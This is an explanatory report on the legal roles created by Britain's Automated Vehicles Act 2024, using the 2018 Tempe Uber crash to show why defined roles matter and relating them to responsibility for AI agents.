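# Legal roles for people and companies responsible for autonomous systems: Britain's self-driving law and its use for AI agents

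## Why give the supervisor of an autonomous system a defined legal role?

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. Road law has traditionally centred on the driver, but a self-driving vehicle has no driver in the usual sense, so the Act divides the driver's responsibilities among three parties. The *authorised self-driving entity* (ASDE) is the company or other person with general responsibility for a vehicle continuing to drive itself safely and legally. The *user-in-charge* is an individual in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so, while a self-driving feature authorised for use with such a person is engaged. The *licensed operator* is the organisation that must detect and respond to problems on journeys with no user-in-charge.

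In the British documents, "no-user-in-charge" describes a mode of operation, not a person. A no-user-in-charge feature is one the authorities have approved to work with nobody in position to drive. The whole scheme applies only to vehicles that pass the *self-driving test*, which requires that the vehicle can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it and nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

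AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as using software or making purchases, with limited human direction. When an agent causes damage, someone has to decide which of the people involved should be held responsible. The British roles are one example of how to settle that question in advance.

### What the driver carries

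The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the first consultation paper from the two public law-reform bodies behind the British scheme, sorts a driver's obligations into six groups. A driver must hold a licence, be fit to drive (which rules out drugs and more than a little alcohol), and avoid distractions such as a handheld phone. A driver who injures someone by driving carelessly must compensate them, and must carry insurance to cover this. The state can prosecute a driver for the driving itself, such as speeding or driving dangerously. It can also prosecute for offences that have little to do with the driving itself, such as failing to insure or maintain the car, failing to report an accident, or letting a child travel without a seatbelt.

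One person could do all of this, so there was no need for the law to separate the groups. When software does the steering, the child still needs a seatbelt and the car still needs insurance, but there is no longer an obvious person to prosecute for careless driving.

Existing case law gives little help in deciding who is driving a car that steers itself. British courts say that the essence of driving is using the driver's controls to direct the vehicle's movement, but they have applied this test loosely. An English court held that a man who pushed his car along with one hand on the steering wheel was not driving it, while Scottish judges held that a drunk man doing much the same thing was driving. Another English court found that a drunk man was driving when he let his car roll 30 feet with the steering locked and no key in the ignition. A judge might or might not extend these decisions to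 somebody sitting in a self-driving car, and that person would find out only after a crash.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Responsible" has several meanings here. A *duty* is something a person must do or avoid, such as watching the road or maintaining the brakes, and it exists before anything goes wrong. *Criminal liability* is exposure to punishment by the state, usually for breaking a duty with some degree of personal fault. *Civil liability* is the obligation to pay for harm, and an insurer can pay on behalf of someone who committed no crime.

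*Regulatory accountability* is a company's duty to answer to a public authority that grants it permission to operate and can attach conditions, impose fines or withdraw the permission. The authority can act even if nobody has been hurt. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* describes the British version, in which the regulator responds to driving that would be criminal for a human by working with the ASDE to stop it happening again, and can impose sanctions if needed.

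These can fall on different parties after a single accident, as happened after a 2018 crash in Arizona. That crash remains the standard example of what goes wrong when a person supervises a machine without a well-defined role.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023). The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an employee, sat in the driver's seat as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and the system and to take over if necessary.

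The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

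With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before responding, because Uber had built in a delay so that false alarms could clear and the human could take over. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had set the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, but the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

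The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations. The factory braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The exact count deserves some caution because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent British track test with a dummy also suggested that the braking would have helped.

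Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough time. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data contradict this. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on another phone, but no jury ever decided between these accounts.

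Uber contributed heavily to the crash. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in under a year. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's inadequate supervision of testing. The board does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages.

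Other people had to assign the blame, and did so piecemeal. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Uber settled with the family within eleven days of the crash, on undisclosed terms. Arizona's governor had Uber's testing suspended eight days after the crash. Uber had few conditions to meet, since the state did not require companies to apply before testing with a person on board.

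The criminal case took more than five years. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they handed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote to her Maricopa counterpart that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She sent the file back and recommended expert work on what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the felony could become a misdemeanour. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that an accident was only a matter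 of time.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* for cases where an autonomous system causes a harm for which no person can properly be held responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains how the gap arises. Manufacturers are ordinarily responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that runs on autonomous algorithms can behave in ways its maker could not foresee or control, which makes it hard to justify blaming the maker. The user could not foresee the behaviour either, and the machine itself has no legal personality. On this reasoning, society must either ban such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

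The argument depends heavily on the word "foresee", and the Tempe crash fits it badly. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers had met jaywalkers and were trained to expect them, but its software could not predict that anyone would jaywalk. The NTSB thought that the company should have anticipated the danger. There was still a gap, at least in criminal law and for the company's share of the fault. Polk gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she lacked evidence or a suitable offence. But Arizona had given Uber very few duties specific to testing that it could have broken, and a gap can come from missing law as well as from unpredictable machines.

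The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure, which she called a *moral crumple zone*. A human operator who had little control over how the system behaved takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

Vasquez was only partly in a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake pedal and a clear view but was looking elsewhere. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive person would not have needed to. But people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and it is much less clear that an ordinary person could have stayed attentive, alone, on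 a loop Vasquez had already completed 73 times. Uber had also removed the second crew member and disabled the car's factory automatic braking, so almost everything depended on her. Elish's idea does not require the operator to be innocent. Vasquez could have been at fault and still have taken all the blame in the criminal courts for a fault she shared with her employer.

If a law requires that some human always answer for the machine, the blame will usually fall on the person sitting next to it, who is easiest to reach. Excusing that person may leave nobody responsible. The best argument for defined roles is that avoiding both scapegoats and gaps in responsibility requires the same law to excuse one party and hold another responsible. The British scheme attempts roughly this.

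### What a statutory role adds, and what it costs

Vasquez's instructions (hands hovering over the wheel, foot over the brake, no phone) came largely from Uber's training and company policy. Duties set by statute are public, so everyone involved can read them before the journey starts. The person in the seat then knows what they still have to do and what they can leave to the machine.

A statute can also settle in advance who must answer when an autonomous system goes wrong. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's review, recommended that the ASDE register with the authorities as the first point of contact for problems. A carmaker and a software firm then cannot spend years disputing which of them is responsible. The law can set conditions for each role: the company must show that it was closely involved in assessing the vehicle's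 safety and that it could pay for a recall, and a user-in-charge must be qualified and fit to drive. A regulator can respond to a pattern of bad driving with compliance notices and fines, whereas a prosecutor generally has to wait until a crime has been committed.

Vasquez would not have been a user-in-charge under this scheme. Uber's system needed a human watching it, so it would have failed the self-driving test, and British law would most likely have treated her as a driver, with a driver's liabilities. The scheme still protects people, because a company that wants its vehicle authorised as self-driving cannot rely, as Uber did, on a human to intervene at a moment's notice.

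A defined legal role can be too rigid, because it fixes assumptions about a technology that is still changing, and some of them will be wrong. Courts judging fault case by case are slow and unpredictable, but they can take account of facts that no drafter imagined. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission worried that "premature or over-rigid intervention could stifle innovation", while late intervention could endanger people. They ran into the problem themselves when they named the company's role after the automated driving system, and had to rename it after consultees pointed out that the system's safety can't be separated from the safety of the whole vehicle. They decided to leave more to regulators' discretion than they would in a mature industry. That helps, but it also reduces the certainty that made a statutory role attractive.

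### Developers, deployers and overseers

An AI agent has *developers*, who build it; *deployers*, who put it to use; and *overseers*, the individuals whose job is to watch it and step in. In Krook's example of how agents differ from earlier AI, an agent recommends a train from Paris to London and also books the ticket. The user sets the task, and the agent carries it out within limits set by the developer.

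In Tempe, Uber was both developer and deployer, and Vasquez was the overseer. With AI agents, these positions can be split among more parties. One company may train the model, a second may connect it to a payment system, and an employee of the second may check what it does without dealing with the first. One person can also be both deployer and overseer, as when somebody sends an agent to buy a train ticket and watches it do so.

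## How did Britain arrive at its three roles, and how much of the law is in force?

In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to work out how the law should change for self-driving vehicles. The commissions said that nobody had previously asked either of them to adapt the law to circumstances that mostly did not yet exist. They published consultation papers in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020, and a joint final report in January 2022, about ten months behind their original schedule.

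All three roles in the Act go back to the first paper, but each changed during the process. That paper drew 178 responses, totalling more than 2,600 pages, from carmakers, software firms, insurers, lawyers, police officers, cycling groups and members of the public.

### The company

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission first called the company role the *automated driving system entity*, an idea they took from Australia's National Transport Commission. Every automated driving system would need an entity to apply for authorisation, vouch for the system's safety and face sanctions from a regulator if things went wrong. In their June 2019 analysis of the consultation responses, the Commissions counted 112 of 130 respondents in favour and three against.

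Most of the doubts were practical. A robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority warned that the entity might be a shell company, in which case the chain of responsibility "could lead nowhere". FiveAI, a British self-driving start-up, feared that tests of company size or trading history would shut out newcomers, and wanted insurance to cover any financial weakness.

Uber objected that perhaps no single company controls enough of what a self-driving car does to answer for all of it. A ride-hailing platform may influence the car's route, for example, and a manufacturer may fit one firm's driving system into another firm's car. Living Streets Hackney, a local pedestrian group, worried instead that employees would have little reason to protect pedestrians if only a limited company could be liable.

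The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) deals with Uber's problem by making one body responsible anyway. Every authorised vehicle must have a designated entity at all times, and the entity's name goes on a public register. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to do what the authorities require of it. Ministers will set the details in regulations, so FiveAI's question about how much money is enough is still open. By their final report, the Commissions had given the role its present name, authorised self-driving entity.

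### The person in the driving seat

The Commissions began with a car that can drive itself for part of a journey and stop safely if something goes wrong, but needs a human to finish the journey. They proposed that this human, the user-in-charge, would take over at a planned point or after the car had stopped. The user-in-charge would have to be qualified and fit to drive, but would not count as a driver while the system was engaged. Of the 139 people and organisations who answered, 79% agreed.

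Respondents liked the name "user-in-charge" less. The Commissions had chosen "user" because the law already places insurance and maintenance duties on a vehicle's users, and "in charge" because drink-driving law covers people in charge of a vehicle as well as those driving it. TRL, a transport research organisation, pointed out that the person is not in charge of anything while the car drives itself. The law firm Burges Salmon complained that "user" suggests too little responsibility for somebody who may have to drive. Respondents offered 24 alternatives, half of which contained the word "driver", but the Commissions kept their own term.

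Several companies wanted the user-in-charge to be able to work from a control room. Transport for London worried that one remote person might have to take over several vehicles at once. The Commissions decided in 2019 that the role should be limited to people in the vehicle or within direct sight of it, such as someone parking a car from the pavement. The Act's definition covers only a person inside the vehicle.

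The largest change concerns taking over while the car is moving. In 2018 the Commissions did not expect a user-in-charge to do this at short notice, though many respondents worried that it would happen anyway. The Act, however, allows for a *transition demand*, a signal that the user-in-charge must take control within a set time. In June 2020, between the Commissions' second and third papers, United Nations regulators approved rules for motorway lane-keeping systems that work this way. The Act requires the vehicle to keep driving safely and legally while the person gets ready, and to cope safely if the person never responds.

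### The operator

In the first paper, a "licensed operator" was essentially a transport business, like a taxi or bus company, responsible for keeping the vehicle and its driving system ready for use. The Commissions also asked how a vehicle could work with no user-in-charge. Some respondents thought the public would never accept such vehicles, and one predicted gridlock when several of them met at a mini-roundabout and all gave way.

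The companies building the technology described a job that the 2018 definition had largely missed. FiveAI expected someone working remotely to help only when the vehicle signalled for help. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, imagined someone in a control room stepping in once a vehicle had stopped and could not determine how to proceed, then choosing from a list of options. Neither job depends on whether the vehicle is carrying passengers.

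The second consultation still focused on passenger transport, and proposed a national licence for operators of "highly automated road passenger services". In the third, the Commissions moved to a licence for overseeing any journey without a user-in-charge, whether or not it carried paying passengers. This makes sense, since a driverless delivery van also needs someone to notice if it breaks down and blocks a junction.

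The final report recommended interim permits for passenger services, and the Act keeps these permits separate from the operator's licence. A permit lets a company carry passengers without complying with the ordinary taxi, private hire and bus laws. Ministers can require an operator to hold a permit as well as a licence, so a robotaxi company may need both.

### Why there is no role in between

The central choice in the scheme is that a person in the driving seat either is a driver, with all of a driver's liabilities, or has no duty to watch the road. The Commissions could have added an intermediate role for someone who has to monitor the car and shares the blame if it crashes.

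In 2018 the Law Commissions asked whether it should be a crime for a user-in-charge to know of a risk of serious injury and fail to take reasonable steps to avert it. In their example, a car edges forward without detecting a casualty on the ground while the person inside ignores bystanders' shouts. Of 126 respondents, 49 wanted the offence, 27 opposed it and 50 gave another answer. McLaren Applied Technologies, an engineering firm, argued that without some such obligation there was "not much point" in having a user-in-charge.

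The Commissions themselves gave reasons against a law that suggests a human ought to step in. Developers may count on the human and make the system less safe than they should. It also becomes less clear who is responsible. And someone who has not been watching the road may well make things worse. TRL gave the example of a person on a motorway who looks up, sees a hazard ahead and swerves into the next lane, killing a motorcyclist they did not know was there.

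Burges Salmon also noted that limiting the offence to people who are aware of a risk would give users-in-charge an incentive to pay no attention. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, thought that Scots law could already punish the extreme case as culpable and reckless conduct. Parliament did not create the offence.

Sharing blame would also have meant deciding who was driving when a person took over just before a crash. The Commissions asked whether the vehicle should still count as driving itself if a user-in-charge takes the wheel to prevent a crash that the system is causing, and fails. Forty per cent of respondents said it should, and 34% disagreed. The Crown Prosecution Service called it "artificial" to say that a person at the controls is not driving.

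Deciding where to draw the line was harder than deciding whether to have one. Many respondents used the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3, the person can stop watching but must respond if the car alerts them to take over. At Level 4, the car can reach a safe state without help. Respondents disagreed about where one level ended and the next began, and that disagreement was a reason not to write the levels into law.

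The carmakers' trade body, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, argued that the person in a Level 3 car should be a user-in-charge. It also warned against British rules that differed from international ones. Insurers replied that a car that needs a human as its fallback only assists a driver. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, thought it "complete madness" to authorise Level 3 at all. When the Commissions asked whether the person in such a car should be free to do other things, 16% said yes and 52% said no.

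Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, made probably the best argument for a strict threshold. A motorist may notice no difference between Level 3 and Level 4 on 99% of journeys, but Level 4 could cost much more to build. If the law lets people answer email at Level 3, few will pay extra for the safer Level 4 car.

The Act draws its line using the self-driving test, which depends on whether a person must monitor the car rather than on its level of automation. A person can be a user-in-charge if they only have to respond to transition demands and the car can cope when they don't. This gave carmakers a way for some Level 3 cars to qualify, and gave insurers a requirement that safety must not depend on the person responding in time.

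Much of the case against an intermediate role rests on evidence that people monitor automation badly. Yet the law requires drivers to monitor cars that still need supervision, and holds them fully responsible when they fail. In 2019 Cycling UK called the stage at which a car largely drives itself but still needs supervision the riskiest of all, and wanted such vehicles kept off public roads. The Act does not keep them off, and it gives a motorist supervising a very capable system no more protection from blame than before.

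### What is in force

The government accepted the Commissions' recommendations in August 2022 and introduced a Bill in November 2023. The Bill received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but this changed very little on the road. Only Part 7, on general matters, took effect that day, according to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). The rest comes into force when ministers make regulations for it.

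They have started with peripheral parts of the scheme. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that, since 1 January 2026, the existing offence of vehicle tampering has covered self-driving equipment and software, and the law on vehicle parts has also covered software. Most of Part 5, on passenger permits, came into force on 15 May 2026.

The core of the scheme is in Part 1, which contains the rules on authorisation, the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) and the licensed operator. None of it had come into force by June 2026. Even once it is in force, ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a Statement of Safety Principles, approved by both Houses of the UK Parliament, has taken effect. All three roles depend on an authorised vehicle, so in December 2026 Britain has no ASDE, user-in-charge or licensed operator.

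The statement of safety principles is still in draft, and the consultation on it closed in September. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, a ministerial announcement of 17 June, Lightwood (2026) says that the government will lay the final version before Parliament in 2027. The draft requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It sets out this standard under five headings, including how a vehicle controls its movement, anticipates hazards and deals with other road users.

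The duties are less settled. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2025), ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. It covered authorisation, users-in-charge and transition demands, operator licensing, data, insurance, fines and the investigation of incidents, which is most of what is needed to put the three roles into practice. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported on 28 July that the government had not yet published a response.

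The government originally planned for the Act to be working in 2026. In 2025 it postponed this, and the target is now the second half of 2027. That schedule looks tight, because Parliament has to approve the safety principles, ministers have to write the regulations, and officials then have to assess vehicles against them. A delay at any stage would probably delay the rest.

Passenger permits are further along. Simmons & Simmons note that companies have been able to apply to join a pilot scheme since 22 May 2026. A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will last 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. The government grants the permit, but for a taxi-like service it needs the consent of each local taxi licensing authority. An authority that doesn't respond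 within six weeks is treated as having consented.

In London, this gives TfL one chance to refuse, and TfL has no say over whether companies may test vehicles on the city's streets. London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), an October report by the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, argues that TfL should have the licensing power itself. Enforcement is also incomplete because ministers left the Act's civil sanctions for breaking permit conditions out of the provisions they brought into force in May. The Act does let ministers provide for permits to be suspended or withdrawn.

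### Who is driving London's robotaxis?

On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying paying passengers in London. They use Ford Mustang Mach-E cars fitted with Wayve's system, and a person behind the wheel can steer or brake if there is a problem, according to the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more* (2026).

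*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies behind the service did not use the new permits. TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the ordinary category for minicabs. A licensed driver must therefore sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible as the driver throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. A Bloomberg journalist who took a ride said the driver's hands hovered over the steering wheel.

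The London driver's position is close to Rafaela Vasquez's in Tempe. The driver has a TfL licence and works under different company rules, but has the same basic task of watching a car that mostly does not need help. None of the protections for a user-in-charge apply. If the software goes through a red light, the driver is the obvious person to prosecute.

A permit alone would not have changed this, because it removes the taxi and private hire rules, including the requirement for a licensed minicab driver, but does not make anyone a user-in-charge or turn the company into an ASDE. A safety driver on board would most likely still be the driver under ordinary road law. Popa found that no operator in London had finished even the first stage of the permit process by early September. Uber's head of autonomous mobility told the Associated Press that the approval process for running without a safety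 driver was "still playing out". In October the London Assembly reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

Wayve calls the service the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. From 7 January 2027, regulations will reserve "autonomous", "self-driving", "driverless" and similar words for vehicles that the government has authorised under the Act or listed under the 2018 law on insuring automated vehicles. It is unclear whether they will stop a company from describing its rides this way, because the offence of misusing these words concerns the promotion or supply of a vehicle. A broader offence in the Act also covers misleading communications about services, but it had not come into force by June 2026.

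## What does the company behind a self-driving vehicle answer for?

When a Wayve car carries a passenger through London today, the licensed driver behind the wheel answers for how it drives. If ministers authorised the car as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act, a company would answer instead. That company, the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), would have to keep the vehicle up to the standard required for authorisation, and would answer to a government regulator rather than a criminal court.

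### Passing the self-driving test

A new model of car already needs type approval, which covers technical safety and environmental performance and mostly follows international rules. Authorisation is a second decision, which Britain makes on its own. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission kept the two separate because Britain must accept approvals that other countries issue under a United Nations agreement, but can decide its own road rules and who is liable for breaking them. A car with type approval but no authorisation can still be sold, but the person in the driving seat is still the driver, however well the software steers.

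Section 1 of the Act contains the self-driving test. Somebody must have designed or adapted the vehicle so that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. The UK Parliament defined all three adverbs:

- A vehicle travels *autonomously* if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving.
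- It travels *safely* if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard".
- It travels *legally* if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

The first definition allows some human attention. A vehicle probably still counts as travelling autonomously while an employee in a control room looks out for stranded cars, but it does not count if a safety driver is ready to brake. The result can also vary by place, so a vehicle might meet the definition on a dry motorway but not on a snowy lane.

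The word "acceptably" allows a vehicle to pass even though it will occasionally crash or break a traffic rule. The Commissions thought the choice of how much risk to accept was political, and wanted ministers to make it. Nobody they consulted argued that the economic or social benefits of self-driving vehicles could justify more deaths or injuries.

### Careful and competent drivers

When ministers assess whether a vehicle is safe, they must have particular regard to the statement of safety principles. Its aims, set by section 2, are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. Once Parliament has approved the first statement, later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

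Most of the ten principles in the current draft describe ordinary good driving. Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adjust to the weather, behave predictably, take care around vulnerable people and respond to the emergency services. Two principles are specific to machines. A vehicle should drive itself only within the limits of its design, and its developers should take account of the country where it will operate. If they compare it with human drivers, for instance, they should use a sample that represents British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The last principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A car that protected motorists by putting cyclists at greater risk would conflict with this principle even if total deaths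 fell.

A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) calls the bar "high" for this reason. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). But some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious, given what the machines can do.

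*Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) gives the government's reasons for not setting a standard higher than careful and competent driving. The government said that a higher standard would exceed the one in a draft UN regulation, would probably delay deployment, and has no measurable definition. The last reason is weak, because the government found no clear definition of careful and competent driving in the responses either.

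Ministers also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some years, British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met such a target. The Commissions cited a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that automated vehicles would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence, from deaths alone, that they had a death rate 20% below the American average.

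Officials therefore plan to judge how a vehicle behaves. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which will handle authorisations, has worked with the driving-test agency to adapt driving examiners' framework. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

The government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but unproven. Software can fail in ways that no examiner would think to test, as Uber's did in Tempe when it disregarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it relabelled her. The most encouraging evidence comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, whose researchers found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. But the government's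 consultation paper treats this as a comparison with average drivers, and all the miles were driven in the United States. Section 38 requires ministers to monitor authorised vehicles in Britain and report on them every year, which should eventually provide better evidence.

### Authorising a feature

The Commissions recommended that an applicant submit a *safety case*, a set of documents containing claims about the vehicle's safety, the evidence for them and an argument linking the two. The evidence could come from simulation, test tracks and road trials. The Commissions also wanted the vehicle to record where and when its self-driving feature switches on and off. Without the location, investigators may struggle to match a minor collision to the vehicle's data, because witnesses seldom know the exact second it happened.

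If the vehicle passes the test and meets the other requirements, ministers may authorise that vehicle alone or every vehicle of its type. Section 4 requires the authorisation to name each feature that enables the vehicle to pass, and to specify how that feature switches on and off, whether it works with or without a user-in-charge, and where and in what circumstances it may operate.

A car might have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that works without anyone in the driving seat. The authorisation must make it possible to tell which feature, if either, is engaged at a given moment, because responsibility changes when a feature switches on.

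Under section 10, the authorisation takes effect when ministers enter it in the public register of ASDEs and their vehicles. An injured cyclist who knows the model of car should be able to use the register to find out which company answers for it.

### What the ASDE takes on

Section 6 gives the ASDE "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The ASDE's binding duties will come from requirements that ministers must write to achieve this, so far as they consider it reasonably practicable. The Commissions expected an ASDE to update the software, explain the limits of each feature to users, share data with regulators and cooperate with crash investigators.

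The company remains responsible for the vehicle throughout its life. A car that passed at launch can fail later even if nothing in the car changes, for example when a council lowers a speed limit and the car's map still shows the old one.

A company must meet three conditions to hold the role. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport suggested what might count towards each:

| Condition | Evidence that might count |
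| --- | --- |
| Good repute | Relevant criminal convictions of the company or its senior people; character references; disciplinary action by a professional or regulatory body |
| Good financial standing | Any past insolvency; outstanding debts, claims or court judgments; audited accounts, credit ratings and available funds |
| Competence | Record of complying with regulation and licensing in its field; other regulators' assessments of its repute |

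The good repute test comes from bus and lorry licensing, and it fits a software company imperfectly. A bus or lorry operator is not of good repute if it has more than one conviction for serious or road transport offences. An ASDE is not convicted when its vehicles break traffic law, so a test based only on convictions would miss its most relevant failures. Ministers could fix this by also counting the vehicles' infractions.

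A clean regulatory record, the suggested evidence of competence, is a poor guide to whether a firm can build software that recognises a pedestrian. More usefully, the department might also require a documented safety management system that sets out who is responsible for what and which skills they need.

The department wants the ASDE to be able to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life, and for any penalties or redress. It would accept a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance as proof, which helps start-ups that can't set aside large reserves. But an overdraft does little to guarantee that a start-up will still be updating a car in fifteen years. If the ASDE collapsed and nobody replaced it, ministers would have grounds to withdraw the authorisation. The owner would then have to drive the car manually, or couldn't use it at all if it had no steering wheel.

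### When the software changes

A car's software may change after officials assess it. The department asked in its call for evidence when a change should require reauthorisation.

An ASDE that wants its cars to drive in a new city, or at night when they are authorised only for daytime, needs ministers to vary the authorised locations and circumstances. Section 9 of the Act lets ministers make only variations that they could have included in an original authorisation, so the cars would have to pass the self-driving test in the new conditions too.

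A bug fix that doesn't change the system's features or the places it can be used is harder to classify. FiveAI told the Commissions that self-driving systems are highly sensitive to small changes, and warned that a fix in one place can cause a fault in another. Reviewing every patch would delay urgent repairs, but if officials reviewed none, a company could gradually replace the software that officials had tested. A likely compromise is to review only significant changes, but somebody has to decide which changes are significant, and the company will know far more about that than the regulator.

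### Carmaker or software firm?

The car and its driving system often come from different companies. London's robotaxi service combines a Ford car, Wayve's software and Uber's app. The Act requires one ASDE for each authorisation but does not specify which company that should be. The Commissions thought it could be the vehicle manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture between them. Whoever took the role would have to vouch for the information submitted.

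The Commissions once considered letting a developer get its driving system approved separately and then fit it to suitable cars. Engineers who responded to the consultation objected that moving a sensor changes its field of view and how much dirt it collects, and that cars differ in size and in how well they brake. An approved system and an approved car may therefore be unsafe together. For this reason, authorisation covers the whole vehicle, and a software firm that becomes the ASDE must answer for all of it, including the brakes.

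In London, Wayve looks like the natural ASDE because it designed the part that drives. But if Ford changed the car's braking and caused an accident, Wayve would still have to answer to the regulator. Wayve would need a contract requiring Ford to warn it about such changes and perhaps to share the cost if they went wrong. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, suggested to the Commissions a stricter rule that would require the developer to apply together with the carmaker or show that the carmaker's systems no longer matter.

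A wealthy carmaker might also leave the role to a software partner with few assets, and the financial condition is the main protection against that. But a company can't avoid penalties just by giving up the role, because section 37 allows the regulator to penalise a former ASDE for things that happened while it held the role.

### How running a red light becomes an infraction

Under section 44, a *traffic infraction* is anything a vehicle does while an authorised feature is engaged that would make somebody liable to a penalty charge, or that would be an offence if an individual were in control. When deciding whether there would have been an offence, the regulator must assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state of the notional individual".

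Suppose a camera photographs a self-driving car crossing a stop line after the light has turned red. In the process the Commissions described, the police write to the car's registered keeper as usual. The keeper replies with data showing that the self-driving feature was engaged, and the police pass the case to the regulator. The regulator then considers whether a human driver would have committed an offence by doing the same. Driving through a red light is an offence regardless of what the driver noticed or intended, so the car has committed an infraction whether its software misread the signal or mud covered one of its cameras.

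Because of the assumption about mental state, the regulator does not have to decide what software "intended". The assumption also excludes offences that depend on a guilty mind. If the same car hit a pedestrian, the regulator could not treat the collision as equivalent to an intentional assault, because nobody could prove the intention, but it could treat it as equivalent to careless or dangerous driving. Courts judge those offences by comparing the driving with what they would expect of a competent and careful driver.

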